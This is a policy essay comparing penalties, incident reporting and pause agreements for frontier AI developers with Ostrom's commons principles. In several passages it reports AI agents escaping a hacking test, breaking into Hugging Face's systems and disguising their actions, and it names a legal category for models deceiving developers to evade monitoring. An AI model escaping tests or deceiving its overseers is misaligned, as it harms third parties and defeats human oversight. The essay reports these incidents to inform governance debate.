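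Janssen's experiment had no graduated penalties, but a later laboratory experiment with a common pool compared strict penalties with graduated ones, which depended on a player's record of breaking the rules. The graduated penalties led to more cooperation in the long run. Some evidence also suggested that penalties worked better when players had chosen the type themselves, which fits Ostrom's third principle.

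*Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning* (Zosh, Pape and colleagues, 2024) simulated users who learned by trying out different actions on a shared resource, while a simulated planner set the penalties. Graduated penalties emerged, which makes sense if users sometimes overstep a limit while still learning where it is.

Both results support Ostrom's principle when people have time to learn, but they are less useful for a resource that a single violation could destroy.

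### The fines AI developers face

The table shows the main fines as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Maximum fine | Does it rise for repeat offences? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 99 (banned practices) | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No fixed step | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 (general-purpose models) | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No fixed step | Since 2 August 2026 |
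| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |

Article 101 matters most to frontier developers, and Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now use it. Article 99 sets three tiers of fines for different kinds of breach. Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* emphasises that these amounts are ceilings and that the actual fine depends on the case. European regulators can therefore start with a small fine and move up to a very large one, much as the Japanese villages could go from demanding sake to banishment.

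The American states have much less room to graduate penalties. All three laws tie the fine to the severity of the violation, but Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows that California's maximum doesn't rise for repeat violations. New York's maximum triples after the first violation and then stays the same, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026). Violations in all three states include failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making certain false statements, and breaking the company's own safety framework.

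Illinois adds a penalty for skipping the annual audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as SB 315 is now called, a large developer must also file a yearly statement of who owns it and whom officials can contact. After a hearing, a state agency can charge a company that doesn't file $1,000 for each day it is late. New York charges the same daily amount for disclosures a company fails to file, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). These are the most gradual penalties in the state laws, but a year's delay would cost only $365,000. Illinois also pays the civil penalties it collects into a fund belonging to the attorney general's office, which brings the cases, so the office has some of the same motive to enforce the law as Törbel's official, who kept half the fines.

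Lawmakers cut the state fines before the laws passed or took effect. California reduced the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill. New York's maximums were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki. When Illinois' governor signed SB 315, the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, called the law a beginning and said "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", as Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* (2026) reports.

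### When does a fine deter?

For a company that thinks only about money, breaking a rule doesn't pay if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Take an imaginary developer with a turnover of $40 billion and a 50 percent chance of getting caught. Both figures are illustrative.

| Penalty | Amount | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent of turnover | $1.2 billion | $600 million |
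| Repeat violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| First violation in any of the three states | $1 million | $500,000 |

This developer takes in $1 million every 13 minutes. If it could gain $400 million by skipping some safety tests and releasing a model a month early, the European fine would deter it as long as the chance of detection were above one in three. The state fines would not deter it even if detection were certain, and neither would the original fines of $10 million and $30 million.

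A court might count several violations, but even eighty would bring penalties of at most $80 million in California and $238 million in New York, less than the gain from releasing the model early.

However, the fines at Castellón would often have failed this test too, because a few pennies was surely less than the value of water to a farmer with a dying crop. The fines worked because most farmers were willing to follow the rules as long as the others did. Some AI companies may have a similar attitude. According to the findings at the start of SB 53, in AGORA's copy, the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A fine of $1 million might be enough to remind such a company that a document is late.

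Graduated penalties are unlikely to be enough when a lot of money is at stake. A farmer who took water out of turn gained a little each time and could expect neighbours to treat them differently afterwards. A developer might gain hundreds of millions of dollars from one decision, and its rivals can't easily see whether it cheated. The state fines therefore seem adequate for paperwork but not for decisions about when to train or release a model.

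### Penalties other than fines

The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. If our imaginary developer earned a fifth of its turnover there, each day of exclusion would cost it about $22 million, and after 55 days it would have lost as much as the maximum fine. The Commission can end the restriction as soon as the developer fixes the problem, or extend it if the developer refuses. While the restriction lasts, fewer people are exposed to the model.

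Excluding a model from the market has little effect if the company uses it only internally, as with one of the two models in the attack on Hugging Face. Exclusion also hurts European businesses that depend on the excluded model, so regulators may hesitate to use this penalty.

Civil liability rises with the damage, so no one has to set a scale in advance. New York and Illinois don't let private citizens sue over violations of their new AI laws. But Illinois preserves any right to sue under other laws, and New York lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

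A company can't pay more in damages than it has. If a developer worth $500 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but its owners' expected loss is only $5 billion. Lawsuits could make developers careful about ordinary accidents but still do too little to prevent a catastrophe.

Customers can also punish a developer by cancelling contracts, without having to prove anything in court. Fisher Phillips already advises businesses in Illinois to check whether their AI suppliers comply with the law. But customers can only react to incidents they hear about, so this penalty gives developers another reason to keep incidents quiet. It is also weak when every supplier has had similar trouble, as several apparently had in the summer of 2026.

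### Which penalties have regulators used?

The European Union began with its mildest enforcement step in late August 2026, when its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

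According to Mondaq, some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks about compliance. The AI Office can fine a company for a misleading reply and evaluate a model itself if the replies are insufficient.

Like a small fine at Castellón, a request for information shows a company that someone is watching, but it does less to reassure everyone else. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had not named the companies that received requests, and a request doesn't establish that a company has done anything wrong. A developer therefore can't tell whether the Commission has caught any of its rivals, which it would need to know if it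 were willing to comply only as long as they did.

No fine under Article 101 had become public by early December. The penalties in New York and Illinois had not taken effect, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI was only weeks old.

In July 2026, Italy's regulator fined Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, under European data protection law. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* describes the company's failings, including that its Italian service had a privacy notice only in English for more than a year. The case shows that European regulators will fine an American AI company with no office in the EU, although Character.AI's offences had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

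A new ban under the AI Act took effect on 2 December. It covers "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of people without their consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta that day under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission again began with questions, though breaking the new ban can bring a fine of up to 7 percent of turnover.

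### Promises that carry no penalty

Many of frontier developers' commitments are voluntary, and the only penalty for breaking one is a worse reputation. That penalty can be mild. OpenAI gave its evaluators less access than Sam Altman had promised in September 2026, and the company received some critical articles. It kept part of the promise, but it could decide for itself how much.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause, which the company weakened in February. Semafor reported that Anthropic no longer has to pause when it lacks a significant lead, and that it made the change to avoid slowing its development.

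The concern behind this is reasonable, because in the earlier example with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, a developer whose rival is racing is even worse off holding back than racing. A company that promises to stop regardless of what others do is accepting the role of the sucker, which Ostrom's farmers refused.

But Anthropic's new condition differs from conditional compliance because, as reported, it depends on how far ahead the company is, not on whether its rivals hold back. If two developers with that policy were level, both would carry on, even if each would have been willing to stop if the other did. A promise to pause when named rivals also pause, with a way to check that they have, would be closer to what worked on the canals.

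Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in August, six months after weakening the pledge, so a written promise was not its only reason for restraint. But voluntary restraint depends on the company choosing it each time.

SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. A large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. The developer can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a framework included a promise to pause, the developer could be fined $1 million for breaking it, but could avoid the fine by removing the promise first and would face only whatever criticism followed. The law also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague and promise little, because they can be fined for breaking the promises they make.

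Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models is harder to leave. Arab 48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the code's signatories. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that left the code would still have those duties and would need another way to show that it was meeting them.

### What if the first violation is the disaster?

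A penalty that grows with each offence can deter a catastrophe only if smaller offences come first. If a developer's first violation is to release a model that helps someone start a pandemic, a light fine would be absurd, and even a heavy one would come after the harm was done.

Some of Ostrom's villagers faced a milder version of this problem. During the drought in Shiwa, when one broken dike could ruin everyone, the men patrolled together every night instead of relying on fines. For the most dangerous activities in AI, the equivalent is to check before the developer acts, for example by evaluating a model before release and keeping it off the market if it fails. A release check doesn't cover danger from the company's own use of the model.

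Supporters of graduated penalties can reply that smaller failures usually come before a disaster. A company may report an incident late, skip an audit or let its agents escape a test, and each of these failures can carry a penalty. The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of that reply because it was a serious warning in which nobody is known to have died.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the first rogue AI hacks. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considered this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill.

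The gap comes from the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is what developers have to report. SB 53 lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
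- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the last of these can apply before someone gets hurt. It may cover OpenAI's agents, which disguised some of their actions, but the state would have to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, and the definition excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI could dispute both points because its agents were taking a test of hacking skills.

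The narrow definition was partly a political choice. According to the California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. That removed many of the early steps at which a developer could have received a small penalty.

Illinois will improve on California's 15-day deadline by requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has occurred. But it copies California's definition of an incident, so developers would still have had no clear duty to report the attack on Hugging Face. Both states also require companies to regularly summarize the risks from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal a problem earlier, but the companies write them themselves.

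In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) supports SB 53's approach of trusting companies to manage risks while the government checks their claims. But Ziosi says California will have to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Even under a broader definition, a company would have a reason to hide an incident, because reporting it could mean lost business and bad publicity. If it stays silent, it risks a fine for concealment. With a 50 percent chance of detection and a maximum fine of $1 million, reporting saves the company money only if it costs less than $500,000. With a fine of 3 percent of turnover, the company would report even if that cost $600 million. These figures ignore the extra embarrassment of a failed cover-up. The penalty for hiding an incident should therefore be much larger than the penalty for having one, and a company that promptly reports a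 near miss should perhaps pay nothing.

The reply about earlier steps is right in principle, but current law applies it badly. Penalties for AI developers can be graduated, but they should depend mainly on how close a violation comes to catastrophe, and less on how often the company has offended. A late document might bring a daily fine. If an agent escaped a test, the developer might face an outside investigation, and after a second escape it might have to halt that kind of training until the investigators were satisfied. Releasing a model that had failed a safety test would bring the heaviest penalty, whatever the company's record.

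Even this scale of penalties works only if there are some warning signs before harm occurs. It would do nothing about a company that filed every report on time but mistakenly trusted its own tests.

### Where can the parties settle disputes?

Any scale of penalties leads to arguments about whether an incident was serious enough to report or whether a company redacted more than it had to. Valencia's water court settles similar disputes on the spot. When nobody settles them, they can turn violent, as in one case from the review by Cox and colleagues. At Chilika Lake in India, outsiders began to compete with traditional fishing communities in the 1990s, and in 1999 the conflict turned violent and four people were shot. The national government then tried to mediate, with little success.

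A forum doesn't always have to be fast. Irrigation communities in northern New Mexico still share water under agreements they reached in territorial courts more than a century ago. A ruling was worth waiting for because the rivers and fields stayed much the same.

Cases against AI developers can be heard only in slow forums, and the developers' models change while a case is pending. Apart from the daily charges in Illinois and New York, the state penalties require the attorney general to bring a civil action. The Italian case against Character.AI took 20 months from the opening of the investigation to the decision. If open models remain about four months behind the best closed ones, a dangerous skill could be widely available long before a case of that length ended.

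Outsiders have the fewest options. Under Europe's ban on nudification apps, people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, and they can use a special complaint tool for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. If a developer's agents break into a company's systems, the company has no such simple option and has to sue or persuade a regulator to act. Evaluators are in a similar position. METR can object publicly when Anthropic redacts too much, but nobody can rule on the objection.

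A forum for AI disputes would need judges who understand the technology and can see confidential evidence. The heads of Valencia's canals know irrigation because they farm there, but rival developers could hardly judge one another's trade secrets. The European Commission already has a scientific panel of 60 experts, which for now only advises it. A few of these experts could hear a dispute over a redaction or an unreported incident within days and give a provisional ruling, leaving fines and appeals to the courts.

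## Who should make the rules, and at which level?

Courts and expert panels apply rules that others wrote. The cattle owners at Törbel wrote their own rules, and a bad one would have ruined their own pasture. Frontier developers share the danger with nearly everyone else, so rules that suit them may be bad for other people. Similarly, the ten fishers would have voted for extra trips when most of the harm fell elsewhere on the coast.

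Two of Ostrom's principles conflict when applied to frontier AI. In the updated list that Ostrom adopted in her Nobel lecture, one principle is that most people affected by the rules can help change them, and the other is that the government recognises the users' right to make their own rules. A village can follow both because its users are most of the people affected. But if governments let AI developers make their own rules, most of the people affected have no say.

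### The case for developers

Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and they can change a rule faster than a legislature can debate one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology, although regulators would need to use AI to keep up with it. He also doubts that Congress would pay for the work. His example is the American bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. The bureau had too little money and outdated computer systems, even though both parties often supported the controls.

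Some experiments also support letting people make their own rules. In the laboratory study by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, groups that talked and adopted their own penalties earned 90 percent of the maximum possible, after fines. Ostrom's lecture describes a harvesting game that researchers ran with villagers in Colombia. In five villages, players could talk after the first ten rounds. In five others, the researchers instead announced a limit set at the best level for the group, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding the limit. Players under the imposed limit took more than those who could talk.

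But these games could not harm anyone who wasn't playing. The results suggest that developers could make good rules about problems that mainly harm developers themselves, such as the theft of their models. They provide little evidence of how much danger to everyone else developers would accept.

### Capture and exclusion

Economists call it regulatory capture when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Ball, who wants private regulators, explains that this doesn't require corruption. Officials who deal with the same companies every week, and know less than those companies do, find it hard not to defer to them.

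Critics from different political camps have made this charge against Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but objects to an industry policing itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that more regulation would entrench Anthropic because only rich companies could afford to comply. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* also argues that more regulation would entrench the company.

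A rule that benefits Anthropic could still make the world safer, so the company's motives don't settle the question. The state laws also don't look much like a barrier to newcomers, because their heaviest duties apply only to large developers. If companies captured these laws, they used their influence mainly to lower the fines and narrow the definitions.

A joint limit on the pace of development would deserve more suspicion, since it could lock in the leaders' advantage.

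Exclusion would remain a problem even if every developer were honest. Engineers are the right people to decide how to test a model's hacking skills, but they have no special authority to decide what risk of catastrophe the public should accept in return for faster progress. To respect both of Ostrom's principles, developers could draft the technical standards and a body that answers to the public could set the acceptable level of risk.

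### Private regulators with a public licence

Ball's framework divides the work in roughly this way. It builds on an earlier proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and has four main parts.

1. A government commission licenses several private regulators, which must have technical skill and be independent of the industry.
2. A developer may choose one of them and submit to its safety standards and yearly audits.
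3. In return, nobody can sue the developer for damages when a customer misuses its model, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. A regulator can withdraw a developer's certificate. The commission can withdraw a negligent regulator's licence, and then all that regulator's clients lose their protection.

The fourth part is meant to stop developers from flocking to the most lenient regulator. Suppose a lenient regulator saves a developer $40 million a year, the protection from lawsuits is worth $500 million, and each of the regulator's other clients has a 5 percent chance per year of causing a disaster that makes the regulator lose its licence. With one other client, the developer's expected loss is $25 million a year, so joining is worthwhile. With two, the expected loss is about $49 million a year, which is more than the developer saves.

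The safeguard is therefore better at discouraging many developers from choosing a lenient regulator than at discouraging one or two. It also depends on the commission noticing that the regulator was negligent, which would probably happen after the harm.

Ball would keep developers liable for what their models do when the developers themselves are running them. He gives the example of a model that escapes from a test and defrauds people on the internet. Under his framework, OpenAI could still have faced lawsuits over the attack on Hugging Face that happened a year later.

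Victims of misuse have the most to lose from the bargain, since they give up the right to sue in exchange for standards they had no part in writing. Their only influence is through the commission, some of whose members Congress and the president would appoint. Ball mentions a version that would weaken or remove developers' protection from lawsuits for incidents above a set number of deaths or about $500 million in damage. That version seems better suited to a shared risk, since it would leave developers liable in the most serious cases.

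### What developers have agreed so far

Developers already have their own standing organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the voluntary agreement its members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers three kinds of information: flaws in models (such as ways to get round their safeguards), threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security.

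The Forum reports that members have shared collections of such flaws and improved their security as a result. This is its own assessment, but it is plausible because all six companies gain when one warns the others. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have also shared information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that train models on the outputs of American ones. This, too, suits everyone involved. The sharing agreement does not limit how fast a member trains its next model.

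Proposals for such limits came in 2026, with the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July and Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* sets out the essay's three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits. For example, a model that reached a certain level of hacking ability would have to pass specified safety checks before work on it continued. Developers could also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, coordination would extend to the rest of the world, with inspections.

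The White House accord of 29 September is narrower. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit listed the companies that signed.

| Arrangement | Who took part | What binds them |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | A voluntary agreement that restricts how members use shared information |
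| Amodei's essay | Amodei, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis | Nothing, apart from separate pledges to admit evaluators |
| White House accord | President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | A public promise with no legal penalty |

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the three other executives endorsed variations of Amodei's proposal within hours. Endorsing variations was easy because the executives didn't have to agree on a number. None of these arrangements includes a Chinese developer or gives the public a vote, and a company can leave any of them without paying a fine.

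### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

When ten fishers agree to stay ashore, they protect the bay, but they also agree to sell less fish, and their customers may pay more for it. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. But courts usually treat an agreement simply to limit output as illegal "per se", so the companies can't defend it by showing that it did some good. A joint pause in developing and releasing models could fall into that category.

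Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court rejected it in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The court said Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies.

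The question became practical in June 2026, when Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This closely resembles the conditional compliance of Ostrom's irrigators, who followed the rules as long as others did, although Anthropic only stated an expectation and did not commit to it.

Felstead analyses a more detailed scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and the others would stop work on similar models. They would resume once someone found a way to make the capability safe. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

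| Version | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each developer has its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one developer's failed test still stops another's work |
| Formal agreement | Developers promise one another to pause | High, because a court could find it illegal per se |

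Developers could make a pause hold by monitoring one another and penalising cheating, as the irrigators did. But the monitoring reports and fines would also be a plaintiff's best evidence that the companies had made an agreement.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built the case almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a waiver from competition law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

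The plaintiffs don't claim the safety concerns are fake. They may lose, since executives can praise the same idea in public without agreeing to act on it. But a company's lawyers have to take the risk seriously because the plaintiffs want three times their losses. If a court found that a pause had cost customers $2 billion, the companies would owe $6 billion, so even a 10 percent chance of losing would mean an expected loss of $600 million.

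#### Do the companies need an exemption?

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports doubts among lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies even about the narrow waiver Amodei wants.

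Competition officials from both parties have also been sceptical of an antitrust exemption, according to remarks collected in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law had room for safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said companies don't need an exemption for legitimate collaboration on safety because the law doesn't prohibit it.

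Kanter is probably right about most of what the Frontier Model Forum does. In 2014, the two agencies stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, and warning each other about a flaw in a model is much the same. A joint pause differs from a warning because it reduces companies' output. Some of the disagreement over the exemption comes from people using "safety cooperation" to mean both warnings and pauses.

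Legal uncertainty may also discourage lawful cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, which covered only models they had already released. According to an analysis in Lawfare, fear of competition law might be holding back joint work on unreleased models.

Clearer guidance would help with this. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked them to add a safe harbour describing safety work that they would not treat as a violation. The matter was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law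 was enough.

New guidance would not make a joint pause legally safe for the companies, because it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the four consumers. An intermediary would only partly solve the problem, as the shared-auditor version shows. To protect a pause fully, Congress would have to pass an exemption that covered private and state lawsuits. The exemption would need tight limits so that companies couldn't use it to discuss prices or customers. It could specify which test results allow a pause and when the pause ends, and require an official to attend the talks.

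Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model reaches a specified level of danger, since companies that obey a legal order aren't conspiring. He doesn't expect Congress to pass one soon. Such a law would still be better than an exemption, because elected representatives would set the limit and it would apply to every developer in the country. The American Conservative quotes Amodei calling regulation the most effective way to slow development because it covers companies unwilling to cooperate.

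### One incident, six levels

AI governance has several layers, as Ostrom's eighth principle calls for. The table shows what each layer requires when something goes wrong, as of early December 2026.

| Level | What a developer has to report |
|---|---|
| Company | Whatever its own policy requires |
| Industry body | Nothing, though members of the Frontier Model Forum may share warnings |
| US state | "Critical safety incidents" in California, and in New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
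| US federal government | Nothing specific to frontier AI |
| European Union | Serious incidents involving the most capable models, to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities |
| United States and China | Nothing, though the governments have announced a channel for AI incidents |

The federal row may change. *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam) describes several bipartisan bills that would require audits and incident reports, though none had become law by late November. Tam also notes that Connecticut has passed rules that fall under the first row, covering internal channels for reporting risks and whistleblower protection. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends Ostrom's nesting down to the teams and AI agents inside a firm.

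Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and use them in an attack that injures people in several countries. From January, the developer may have to report the incident to California, Illinois, New York and the European AI Office. The four authorities would receive similar accounts, possibly at different times and with different details. No single authority is responsible for comparing these accounts, which is a bigger problem than the paperwork, since that is trivial for a company this large.

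Suppose a developer's agents break out of a test, enter another company's systems and leave before hurting anyone. State law may not require the developer to report it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Whether European law does depends on how serious the harm was. The developer could warn the other members of the Forum, because the sharing agreement covers models that act on their own. But a victim outside the Forum, such as Hugging Face, might hear nothing.

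The current system therefore collects several reports of a disaster and perhaps none of the near miss that could have prevented it.

The Frontier Model Forum thinks companies should report near misses mainly through voluntary channels. It argues that regulators would miss important anomalies if the law required reports of every minor one, and that companies would tell one another less if sharing a warning created a duty to report it to the government. The Forum has an interest in this conclusion because it represents the companies that would have to report. Still, the second concern is reasonable, since farmers would also be slower to mention a leaking irrigation gate if every mention brought an inspector.

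Its solution would still leave six companies knowing about dangers that no public authority has heard of. A government office could instead receive near-miss reports in confidence, with a guarantee that nobody would use a prompt and honest report to punish the company that sent it. It could also accept a single report of a serious incident and forward it to every state and foreign authority entitled to see it. The Forum says it is exploring ways to share some information with governments, which could be a first step.

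The channel between the United States and China is at a much earlier stage. Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. A channel could let one government warn the other that a dangerous model has escaped, but the quality of the warning would depend on what developers had told their own government. American officials can't pass on a near miss they haven't heard about, and no American law requires anyone to report one.

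### Does cooperation between states work like cooperation between villagers?

Ostrom thought that lessons from villages could apply to countries. McGinnis and Ostrom gave three reasons in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*. First, many local and global problems have similar content, such as how to share a limited resource. Second, their logic is similar, because each party is tempted to take more while hoping that others hold back. Third, a global agreement that undermines successful local cooperation is unlikely to last.

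Ostrom and Robert Keohane, a scholar of international relations, compared states with villages in *Local Commons and Global Interdependence*, a book they edited in 1995. States have no world government to enforce their promises, and villagers often can't rely on a distant capital to enforce theirs, so both have to build monitoring and penalties into their agreements.

The comparison works fairly well for a pause between the United States and China, which would depend on each seeing that the other had stopped. It works less well for the parties to the agreement. Each villager speaks for one household and will live with the result, whereas a government speaks for hundreds of millions of people who disagree with one another, and its successor may drop the agreement after the next election.

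### Several regulators or one?

Even without a world government, countries could try to put one authority in charge of AI. Ostrom's work on American cities is the main evidence that several authorities can do better than one. In the 1970s, reformers wanted to merge small police departments into large ones. Ostrom and her colleagues studied policing in Indianapolis, Chicago, St. Louis and other places, and never found a large central department that did better across several measures than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods.

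The most efficient metropolitan areas had many police departments serving residents directly, but only a few radio communication providers and crime laboratories. Nested governance of AI could follow the same pattern, with several governments enforcing their own rules while sharing one well-equipped laboratory for testing models and one collection of incident reports.

Small cities did well partly because dissatisfied residents could move to a place with better services. AI developers can move too, and this is the main objection to having several centres of authority over AI. A resident who chooses a town with poor policing has to live with it, whereas a developer that chooses a country with weak rules keeps the savings while people everywhere share the extra risk. Governments competing for AI companies could therefore lower their safety standards, as Ball fears might happen among private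 regulators.

How easily a company can avoid a law by relocating depends on what triggers the law. If the rules apply wherever a company sells its models, moving its headquarters isn't enough, and it would have to give up its customers there too. Europe's AI Act works this way. That leaves a gap for models a company uses only internally, since it could train and run them in whichever country regulates them least.

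Defenders of polycentric governance reply that several centres can try different rules and back each other up if one fails. Suppose three authorities each have a 50 percent chance of spotting a hidden danger. If they investigate independently, all three will miss it only 12.5 percent of the time. But if they all rely on the same report from the developer, and it leaves the danger out, they will all miss it.

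American states currently offer less of this benefit than you might expect from their number, because their laws share many thresholds and definitions. A near miss that falls outside California's law probably falls outside Illinois' too. Shared definitions make compliance easier for companies, but they don't test which definition works best. Illinois' yearly audits are a more useful experiment, because after 2028 people can see whether they uncover anything that California's approach missed.

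### A floor or a ceiling?

Congress could end the states' experiment by overriding their laws, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. In late November 2026, Tam still described the states as moving ahead while the federal government relied mostly on voluntary measures.

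There is a good argument for national rules. Villages deserved control over their own canals because villagers knew the canals and suffered when they ran dry. California has no special knowledge of a danger that could reach every country, and people in Ohio can't vote for California's legislators. Ball also prefers a federal version of his framework, since companies would then face one standard instead of fifty.

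The outcome depends on whether a federal law sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor would require every developer to report serious incidents and near misses, and would let states add duties. A ceiling would stop states from requiring more than Congress does. If Congress passed a ceiling without a reporting duty, it would remove the only U.S. laws that specifically require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, leaving the White House accord and the Forum's voluntary warnings in their place.

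## What happened when nuclear and chemical companies tried to govern themselves?

If Congress left frontier AI to voluntary promises, developers would mostly have to govern themselves. American nuclear and chemical companies tried this after accidents at single plants turned the public against their whole industries. The nuclear companies seem to have succeeded, but the chemical companies failed at first.

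### A shared reputation

In 1979, a minor cooling fault at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania led to a partial meltdown. Public support for nuclear power fell to 46 percent, from a record 69 percent in 1977, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinions of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, apart from people living within a few miles of a plant.

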